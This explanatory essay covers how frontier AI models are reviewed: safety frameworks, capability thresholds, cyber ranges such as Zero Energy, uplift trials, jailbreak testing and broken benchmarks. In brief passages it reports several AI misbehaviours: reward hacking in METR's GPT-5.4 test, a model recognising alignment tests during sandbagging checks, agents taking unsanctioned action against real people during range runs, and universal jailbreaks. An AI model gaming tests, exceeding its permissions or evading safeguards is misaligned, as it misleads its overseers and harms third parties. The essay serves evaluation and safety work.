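# How reviews of frontier AI models should change as evaluation methods improve

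## What does a review of a frontier model consist of?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by guiding a novice in making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. Independent organisations and governments also run tests, some before release and some after. A single test or measurement is an *evaluation*. The *review* is the whole judgement about the model: the evaluations, any other evidence, the criteria for judging the results, and the decision that follows.

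Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will decide whether to release a model or develop it further. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both of which the companies have revised. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes what such frameworks have in common. In each, the developer names abilities that would bring intolerable risk without sufficient protection, and ties test results to these decisions.

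### From a worry to a decision

Reviewers cannot directly test the worry, for example, that a model could help an attacker break into networks. They first need a threat model that describes who the attacker is, what stops him now, and which steps the model would make easier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, evaluators cannot turn test results into risk assessments without detailed threat modelling.

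Reviewers use the threat model to form a claim that a test could support or refute, such as "this model can take over a small company's network without human help". They cannot test the model on a real company, so they build a stand-in. To test a whole attack, they usually use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for measuring a model's hacking ability. To test a single skill, they may use a capture-the-flag challenge, where the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. Every stand-in leaves something out, so evaluators have to gather evidence that it is close enough to the real thing.

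Tests vary widely in how much time and work they take. In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a pilot scheme that began with automated tests lasting a few days. If those suggested a relevant jump in ability, AISI followed them with one or two weeks of partly manual work. It kept exercises of several weeks for the most worrying cases. These long exercises can include an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar progression among developers. A developer may need no further tests if a model consistently scores below one it has already judged safe. Otherwise, testers look for a bottleneck, a missing skill that still stops the attacker. If they can't find one, they simulate a large part of the attack from end to end.

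Suppose the model takes over the simulated network in four of ten attempts. Judging whether that score is dangerous requires a *capability threshold* and a decision rule. The threshold, which the framework sets, is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger protections or halt. The decision rule specifies which scores count as reaching it. (In 2024, AISI described fixing those scores in advance as a long-term goal.) The developer then releases the model, releases it with stronger protections, offers it to only a few customers, or holds it back. It also publishes a report on the tests and the reasoning, which is all that most outsiders will see of the review.

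### What a score depends on

Evaluators rarely test a model without a *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model carries out a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, a method for preserving relevant context as a session grows longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have reported weaker hacking ability for the same model.

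*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. They rewrite prompts, add tools, train the model further on the kind of task being tested, or let it work for longer. In an AISI cyber-range test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score like that is a lower bound, because an attacker with more money might get better performance from the model.

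*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitors that limit harmful use of a model. They make it harder to measure what the model can do, because a model that refuses a hacking task may still be able to do it. CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, explained in May 2026 that developers therefore often give US government testers a version with reduced safeguards or none.

*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people take its result to show. METR, an independent evaluator, encountered a validity problem when it tested GPT-5.4. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came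 from reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that the test's designer did not intend. After METR discounted those successes, its estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### Four things that can change

A reviewer can revise the test, the interpretation of its score, the threshold and its decision rule, or the framework that contains them. It matters which of these the reviewer revises, as a hypothetical example shows.

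A developer's framework has one rule about hacking. The threshold is the ability to take over a company's network without human help, and under the decision rule, a model reaches it by succeeding in at least five of ten attempts on the developer's cyber range. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework forbids general release until expert attackers have tried and failed to get around the safeguards. The new model succeeds four times, so the developer releases it.

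Now suppose engineers discover that a server in the range crashed during several attempts. They repair it and rerun the whole test, and the model succeeds seven times. The model has not changed, but this result puts it over the threshold, and it was probably over it all along.

The interpretation could also change while the range and the four successes stay the same. Suppose a reviewer notices that in most of the failed attempts, the model ran out of budget while it was still making progress. Four out of ten is then a lower bound on the model's success rate, so the developer can no longer claim that the model falls short of the threshold, only that nobody has yet seen it reach the threshold.

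A developer can change the threshold or its decision rule without learning anything new about the model. Lowering the threshold from five successes to three would block the release on the original four, while raising it to eight would allow the release even with the seven from the repaired range. There can be good reasons for either change, but they have to come from something other than the score, such as security specialists learning that real networks are harder to take over than the range.

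The developer can also rewrite the framework. Suppose the model succeeds seven times and everybody agrees that it has reached the threshold. If the old edition required a halt at that point but the new one requires a published risk assessment instead, the developer can publish the assessment and release the model.

Several of these changes look alike to a customer, because a model that would have stayed in the laboratory is now on sale, or one that would have been on sale is not. But they need different justifications. Logs can show whether the server crashed and whether the model was still making progress. When the developer changes the threshold or the promised response, much of what it decides is how much risk is worth accepting, which can't be settled from logs.

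### Three kinds of claim

Even a sound test supports only certain claims. OpenAI separates three kinds of claim and asks evaluators to say which kind they are making.

A claim about capability under strong elicitation means that the model can do a certain type of task with a set-up about as good as a capable user would make. The evaluator should therefore use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget, and report them.

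To compare models, the evaluator has to hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and run every model through the same harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand. METR's time-horizon measurements work this way.

A claim that safeguards work means that they hold against a particular sort of attacker, so the test has to include an attack of that strength. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew prohibited answers across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that preserved the pattern through long sessions and reapplied it. Testing with simple prompts alone might not have shown how severe the weakness was. Giving testers too many resources can also mislead, by making an unlikely attack look likely.

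One test seldom supports all three claims because the set-ups conflict. Tuning a harness to one model gives the best estimate of that model's ability and spoils the comparison with its rivals. Sharing a harness saves the comparison, but may understate whichever model depends on a feature that the shared harness lacks. A refusal is a nuisance in a capability test, where it hides what the evaluator wants to see, and in a safeguard test it is the hoped-for result. If the invented developer ran its ten attempts with the safeguards off and a custom harness, it has learned something about the model's hacking ability, nothing about the safeguards, and rather little about whether a competitor's model is the better hacker. (OpenAI does accept comparisons in which each system runs in its own best set-up, provided the report labels them as such.)

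OpenAI is advising the evaluators of its own models. However, most of its advice would raise measured capability, which a developer impatient to release is unlikely to ask for. Its request that evaluators run at least a baseline through Codex is more convenient for OpenAI, since Codex is its own product, but users are also likely to use the model through Codex.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

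So far we have discussed what a model can do when someone directs it. Evaluators use a separate term, propensity, for what it tends to do. A model able to take over a network may never attempt it unasked, while a less capable model may try and fail. One success is enough to establish a capability, but a propensity is how often a model does something across many situations, most of which no evaluator has tried. OpenAI leaves claims about propensity out of its guidance because it says more work is needed to understand how the choice of harness affects them.

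Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for one such tendency, sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Apollo gave the model context indicating that high scores might block its deployment or lead to its unlearning the skill. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a further task. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's intermediate reasoning that it had recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples. Because a model may behave differently when it doesn't recognise a test, the near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 behaves elsewhere.

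To assess alignment, METR examines a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse ones. To assess control, it asks whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm without being caught. The answer depends on the agents' abilities and the company's monitoring, regardless of what the agents are inclined to do.

### Who reviews, and who can stop a release

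Developers run the first and usually the largest set of tests, and they alone normally decide whether to release the model. Most other reviewers can only advise them.

METR evaluates how far frontier models can act on their own. It sometimes works with the developer, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and sometimes without any company involvement, as it did for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Companies give METR access and free use of their models, but it accepts no payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research concentrates on deceptive behaviour such as sandbagging. Neither METR nor Apollo can block a model's release. The UK's AISI is a government body with a large testing staff, but it too advises developers and partners with them. In 2024 it judged the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

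The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed again in 2026, as NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that it still had no permanent legal standing at that time. Its position has since weakened. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, said that CAISSI had 10 million dollars a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously,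 said the White House now had CAISSI's staff reporting informally to a White House office.

CAISSI cannot block a release, but its parent, the Commerce Department, has found a way to do so. On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The dispute was about Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had found what the government called a way around them, while Anthropic maintained that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.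 The department lifted the controls on 30 June. It had stopped two models without publishing a test, a score or a threshold, and Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, noted doubts about whether the law allows this use of export controls.

EU law gives the European Commission power to block a model. The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Office may evaluate a model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the Commission to order a developer to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage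 and a first examination indicates a breach of the Act.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office sent developers the first binding requests for information later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Civil-society groups had also urged EU leaders, in an open letter to the European Council, to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines.

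## Why have the tests kept changing since 2023?

Evaluators have had two reasons to replace their tests. Sometimes models scored so high that a test no longer separated them, which evaluators call *saturation*. At other times the test still worked, but reviewers needed to know something else, such as whether a model that answers questions about laboratory work would help someone do that work. The UK's AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 and has published many of its results, so its record shows both reasons.

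### Question-and-answer tests

The quickest way to test a model's knowledge is to give it a few hundred questions. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended questions reveal more of the model's knowledge, and marking the answers takes judgement. In 2024 the AI Security Institute explained how it marked such answers at scale. Specialists wrote a marking scheme, a second language model applied it, and evaluators compared its marks with human experts' marks.

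AISI built one set of questions for chemistry and another for biology, each with more than 280 questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists at the start of 2024. By late 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists, which is a score of roughly 61%.

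So models could still gain marks, but reviewers had needed the experts' score to interpret the others. A reviewer can use the finding that a model is "as good as a biologist". Once a model is far beyond that, he can learn little from another ten marks about whether it has become more dangerous.

The questions also had a weakness that making them harder would not fix. They compare a model working alone with an expert working alone, while the usual worry about biological weapons is a novice working with a model. The novice may ask the wrong question, fail to notice a wrong answer, or understand the answer and still ruin the experiment. The AI Security Institute cautioned in 2024 that automated tests do not mirror real use and that nobody should base strong claims on them alone. It treated a worrying score as a reason to investigate further.

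One way to test models more closely was to ask them for a complete piece of work. In AISI's long-form tasks, a model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure, and a grader marks them out of ten. Instructions that score below five lack something essential, so the experiment could not succeed. Models began to write feasible instructions in late 2024. AISI confirmed in a real laboratory that some of them could work, but this did not show whether a beginner could follow them.

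### Trials with human participants

Researchers have to recruit beginners to learn about them. In an uplift trial, one group gets a model and the other usually gets only internet search.

AISI ran such a study on writing laboratory instructions. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with a model would have. That would still be a large effect, but it concerns only the writing of plans.

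Hong and colleagues tested the question in the laboratory with a randomised trial, published in February 2026. The trial had 153 participants, all novices, and used models from mid-2025. The main endpoint was finishing the whole laboratory workflow, which 5.2% of participants with a model did, compared with 6.6% of those without. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages correspond to four and five people respectively.

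A difference of one person is no evidence that the models hindered people. It is also weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people finished in either group that a trial of this size could detect only a large effect. But the worry was about a large effect. If the models had multiplied the success rate by five, about 25 people would have finished instead of four.

This result is hard to reconcile with the question-and-answer scores. In 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on AISI's questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The novices may have lacked hands-on practice more than knowledge, or they may not have known what to ask. In internal studies that AISI mentions, novices did succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed. However, the most motivated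 participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully. A reviewer who had inferred from the question scores that novices could now do an expert's work would have been wrong about these novices and these models.

Trials like this one are also slow. The researchers must choose the models before the first participant starts, because replacing them halfway would mix two treatments. They then have to do the laboratory work, analyze the results and write the paper. Hong and colleagues published about eight months after their models were current. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported a large change over a shorter period: OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on the company's capture-the-flag hacking challenges between August and November 2025. Progress in hacking may not carry over to biology. Still, a reviewer who used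 the trial in February 2026 to help judge a new model was relying on results from its predecessors.

An old trial can remain useful as a reference point for judging new models. The AI Security Institute proposed in 2024 that human studies should establish which level of ability is worrying, and that quicker automated tests should then track how close models are to that level. A reviewer could run the same automated tests on the new model and the models from the trial. If the new model does no better, the trial's result probably still applies. If it does much better, the trial no longer offers much reassurance. This approach assumes that automated scores rise and fall with how much models actually help novices, which Hong and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt.

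### Long tasks carried out by agents

An *agent* is a model that can use tools and carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Evaluators test agents by choosing tasks with checkable outcomes, asking experts how long a skilled person would need for each, and letting the model try. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task.

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI, using a method developed by METR, estimated that this length takes at most roughly eight months to double.

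These tasks test whether a model can act on what it knows, which question sets can't do. But most still isolate one part of a larger job. AISI has tasks that test self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. On 11 of them, success rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with later ones, such as keeping access to the computers they had copied themselves onto. AISI had simplified the steps, and to replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete every step in sequence without anybody noticing.

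Testing agents also made the evaluator's own choices more important. A model can answer a question in seconds, but an agent can work for days if someone pays for it, so evaluators have to decide when to stop. In one experiment, AISI's staff raised a model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points by spending two weeks improving the harness. Their best harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

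The token budget itself can matter even more, as the gain of up to 59% in AISI's cyber-range test showed. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have published an accurate score for that budget but underestimated what the model could do. Stopping at 100 million has the same problem. When AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens in April 2026, its performance was still improving at the limit, and AISI expected more tokens to improve it further.

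A cap on the budget can distort the apparent rate of progress as well as a model's score. In a 2026 post on agent testing, AISI reported that raising the cap changed how fast frontier models appeared to improve. This could happen if newer models make better use of long sessions than older ones do. A low cap would then hide more of the newer models' ability, making progress look slower than it was.

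Meanwhile, models were passing more of AISI's 95 shorter cyber tasks, which had four levels of difficulty, and this left less room to measure progress. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in the advanced suite, up from 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When AISI asked GPT-5.5 to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company, it succeeded only twice in ten attempts. Cyber ranges are built to test whether a model can combine the steps of an attack, which success on the individual steps doesn't guarantee.

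### Cyber ranges: The Last Ones

In a cyber range, an early mistake can keep a model from completing any of the later steps. Most models still failed for this reason at the end of 2025. On one AISI range with nine flags, models were getting better at capturing the easiest of the first three flags but seldom captured the second or third.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with weak defences, and its designers planted a route to the goal. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. A later checkpoint, a version of the model saved further into its development, completed it in six of ten. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* adds that in three of ten attempts the later checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no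 earlier model had solved.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the improvement from three successes to six reflects a doubling of ability. If both checkpoints had a success rate of about 45%, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the first success is stronger evidence than the success rate.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, provided that someone had already gained access to the network. The test ranges lacked security features that real networks often have, which limited what the model's success could show, so AISI built harder ranges.

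### Cyber ranges: Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network had separate sections for corporate, management and research work, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. Its designers did not deliberately include a route to the goal, and the reviewers had not found a complete one, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

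To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave it that objective and no hints. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run that they completed, while a third had never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the typical times and costs:

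| Model and month of release (2026) | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens. At the same price per token, the 100 million tokens that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones would cost around $230. Many criminals could afford that, though the budget may once have looked generous to an evaluator.

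One model succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts and another in none, so the difference between them is too large to be luck, at least under the conditions of this test. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI said, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

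It is unclear how far the result applies to real networks. Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures their capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' own protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old clutter that real companies accumulate, though that clutter might well have made the models' work easier.

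The most awkward condition was accidental, because AISI's review had missed a misconfigured router in the Zero Energy range. The models could therefore reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login credentials. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI's earlier ranges also gave models initial network access, so the mistake made Zero Energy's starting point more like theirs than its designers had intended.

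Because of the error, AISI can't say that the models broke into a well-defended network from outside. It can still say that once the models had some access, they took control of a network much better defended than the one in The Last Ones, by a route that nobody had planted. The comparison between models probably still holds too, since GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have had the same head start and failed.

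Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version and run the test from two starting positions, one outside and one inside. This is better than only repairing the isolation, because a model might be poor at getting in but excellent once inside, and a score from one starting point would not separate these two abilities.

The missing defenders may matter more than the router. Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on its own challenges in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on isolated tasks in simulating network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on those in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, about the same as the older model's 51%. Zero Energy could not test whether the model would escape the notice of an alert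 security team.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI, which had called Zero Energy's network hardened, but the two teams may have used the word for different defences, and may also have used different harnesses and budgets. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, took a middle position. According to Help Net Security, he thinks that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but that the newest models could, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own.

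### Conversations instead of single prompts

AISI switched off safeguards on Zero Energy because it wanted to measure ability. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators used to rely heavily on sending a model a list of prohibited requests, one at a time, and counting how many it refused. This refusal rate is easy to measure and compare, but it is a poor guide to whether the safeguards will stop a person who, after one refusal, rewords the request, invents an innocent reason, or asks for the answer in harmless-looking pieces.

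For this reason, evaluators also have experts hold long conversations with a model. The expert may follow a planned scenario or start from a broad goal and see how far the model will go along with it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two such tests, on leading systems released six months apart, in which the tester tried to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours on the later one, where it required a new attack. The useful information was the difference in the work required, which a refusal rate would hardly have shown because both systems were jailbroken in the end.

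The time needed to jailbreak a model depends on the tester as well as the model. AISI expected that a novice would need far longer than its expert did. A program might need much less time, and in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can run a similar technique, reviewers will no longer be able to judge much about how well a safeguard protects a model from the time an expert needs to break it by hand.

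Conversation tests also don't measure what happens after the model complies. Its answer may be wrong or unusable by a novice, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk. The tests also have limited coverage. Experts are expensive and, according to AISI, they usually try each scenario only once. A strong result in one area doesn't carry over to another, since AISI has often found safeguards much easier to get around outside biology. Single prompts are cheap, so an evaluator can still use thousands of them to find the areas where a model hardly refuses at all, and save the experts for the rest.

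Some harms in conversation involve no attacker. In June 2026, AISI introduced a benchmark that tests whether AI systems say they are AI when people ask. AISI based it on how real users ask, in five languages and in text and speech.

### How much harder does a new test have to be?

Zero Energy was built with reasonable care, apart from the router. Its designers tried to make it well beyond the models of the day but, like anyone who builds tests slowly, they found that models improved quickly in the meantime.

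Suppose that the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months. Evaluators need *b* months to build a test, and they want it to last for *m* months after that before the best models solve it. From the day they start building, models will go through (*b* + *m*)/*d* doublings by the time the evaluators are ready to retire the test. So the test must be harder than what today's best model can manage by a factor of

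2^((*b* + *m*)/*d*)

If a test takes five months to build and is used for twelve, and the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, that length will double 4.25 times over the 17 months, growing by a factor of about 19. If today's best model can complete tasks that take an expert 10 hours, evaluators need a test with tasks that would take the expert about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Part of that margin will be gone before the test opens, because models will improve by a factor of about 2.4 while it is being built.

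This calculation illustrates the problem but isn't a forecast. Ability may not double at a steady rate, and the hours a person would need are only a rough measure of how hard a range is for a model. But the calculation does show that the answer depends heavily on the doubling time, which evaluators don't know exactly and have recently been getting wrong.

In December 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks, which would lower the factor for the same test to 4.4. AISI later shortened its estimate to 4.7 months (rounded to five in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*), which raises the factor to about 12. In May 2026 AISI said the newest models had exceeded its previous trends.

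A team that trusted the eight-month figure might spend five months building a test 4.4 times harder than the best model could manage, expecting it to last a year. If ability in fact doubled every four months, models would catch up eight and a half months after the team began work. The test would last three and a half months instead of twelve, so a forecast wrong by a factor of two would shorten its useful life by more than two-thirds.

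### What evaluators can do about it

The simplest response is to build tests with many grades of difficulty. In 2024 the AI Security Institute recommended giving partial credit for incomplete solutions, or dividing hard tasks into milestones, so that evaluators could see a model approaching a threshold before it got there. Published success rates on Zero Energy went from 0% to 100% between one OpenAI model and the next, which is the kind of jump graded tests are meant to prevent. Irregular's results are more informative, even though some of its tasks are saturated, because they show separately that success was near the maximum on isolated attacks and around half on evasion, and that the hardest targets had not been breached. Grading doesn't make the hardest tasks any harder, though, so someone still has to add harder ones before models solve them all.

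Evaluators could also build several tests in parallel and open them at intervals, which is in theory the strongest of the responses. If a new range opened every three months, each would have to last only three months after its five months of construction. With a doubling every four months, the required factor would fall from 19 to 4. Halving the construction time of a single yearly range would reduce it only to about 12. However, opening a range every three months would mean having one or two under construction at any moment. Each would need outside experts to design it and review its security, and a hurried review is more likely to miss a misconfigured router.

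Making the tests safe to run also takes time. In 2026, AISI compared an existing range with a new one by running seven models on both, for a total of 122 runs. While doing this, it found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its test environments, and it ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. A programme that opened a new range every quarter would have to repeat this safety work each time.

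Evaluators use forecasts to decide how hard to make a test, but recent forecasts have been poor. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber ability throughout 2026, and models still exceeded them. It would be unwise to stop forecasting, since any decision about how hard to make a test contains a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Evaluators can at least plan for the fast end of the range as well as the middle. Making a test too hard is also a smaller mistake than making it too easy. Models can catch up to a hard test in a few months, and partial credit makes it useful in the meantime, but most of the work that goes into a test that is too easy is wasted.

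Finally, evaluators can test a model again after its release. A score obtained before release reflects the harness and budget used at the time. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed reasons to retest a model, such as its developer adding new tools or outsiders publishing a better agent harness. In late 2024, for example, the best outside harness raised average success on a public software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the strongest basic set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is an obvious candidate for a retest, because the range already exists and AISI has said that a different set-up might succeed.

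Retesting comes too late to prevent a release, and its usefulness afterwards depends on how the developer distributes the model. The developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can take back a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once they are published. For these open-weight models, the useful warning comes earlier, from tests of closed models. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

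## How do reviewers find out that a test is misleading?

A test can be hard enough for the newest models and still give the wrong score. The router that AISI overlooked in Zero Energy made the models' work easier, while other faults make it harder. If a capability test scores a model too low, its developer may release it without the protections it needs. A score that is too high may lead the developer to restrict a harmless model or credit it with work it can't do. To find such faults, reviewers have to examine the tasks, the model's answers and the steps it took to reach them.

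### Broken tasks

Some tasks contain a mistake that makes a good answer fail or lets a bad one pass. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a family of programming tests built from real bug reports in open-source software. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it has to write its own fix. The fix must then pass a full set of automated tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

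OpenAI had already cleaned this benchmark once, in 2024, when it had three engineers check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems.

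In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a detail that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests check all three.

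The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 found them difficult. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and models at 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 points. The audit would also miss most problems with the opposite flaw, tests so lenient that wrong repairs pass, because most of them would be among the problems o3 solved, which OpenAI did not audit.

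OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. One review, in which AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks. The other, in which five engineers reviewed each task, found 249. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The other 445 tasks did not get this deeper review, so the true number could be higher.

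Frontier models had gone from passing 23.3% of these tasks to passing 80.3% in eight months, which is odd if about 30% of the tasks were broken. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the agents found only 531 sound tasks, and the engineers only 482. So the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Some had tests that checked too little, but neither review found enough of those to explain all the passes. For the rest, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description left out. A reviewer therefore can't correct the score by adding or subtracting 30 points.

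OpenAI has an interest in these results because customers use such benchmarks to compare its models with its rivals'. It stopped reporting the SWE-bench Verified score rather than delete the flawed problems the audit found and re-score every model. Deleting them would have removed problems that were hard for its own model and kept any flawed ones that only its rivals' models failed. Both audits also embarrassed OpenAI, which had curated the first benchmark and recommended the second.

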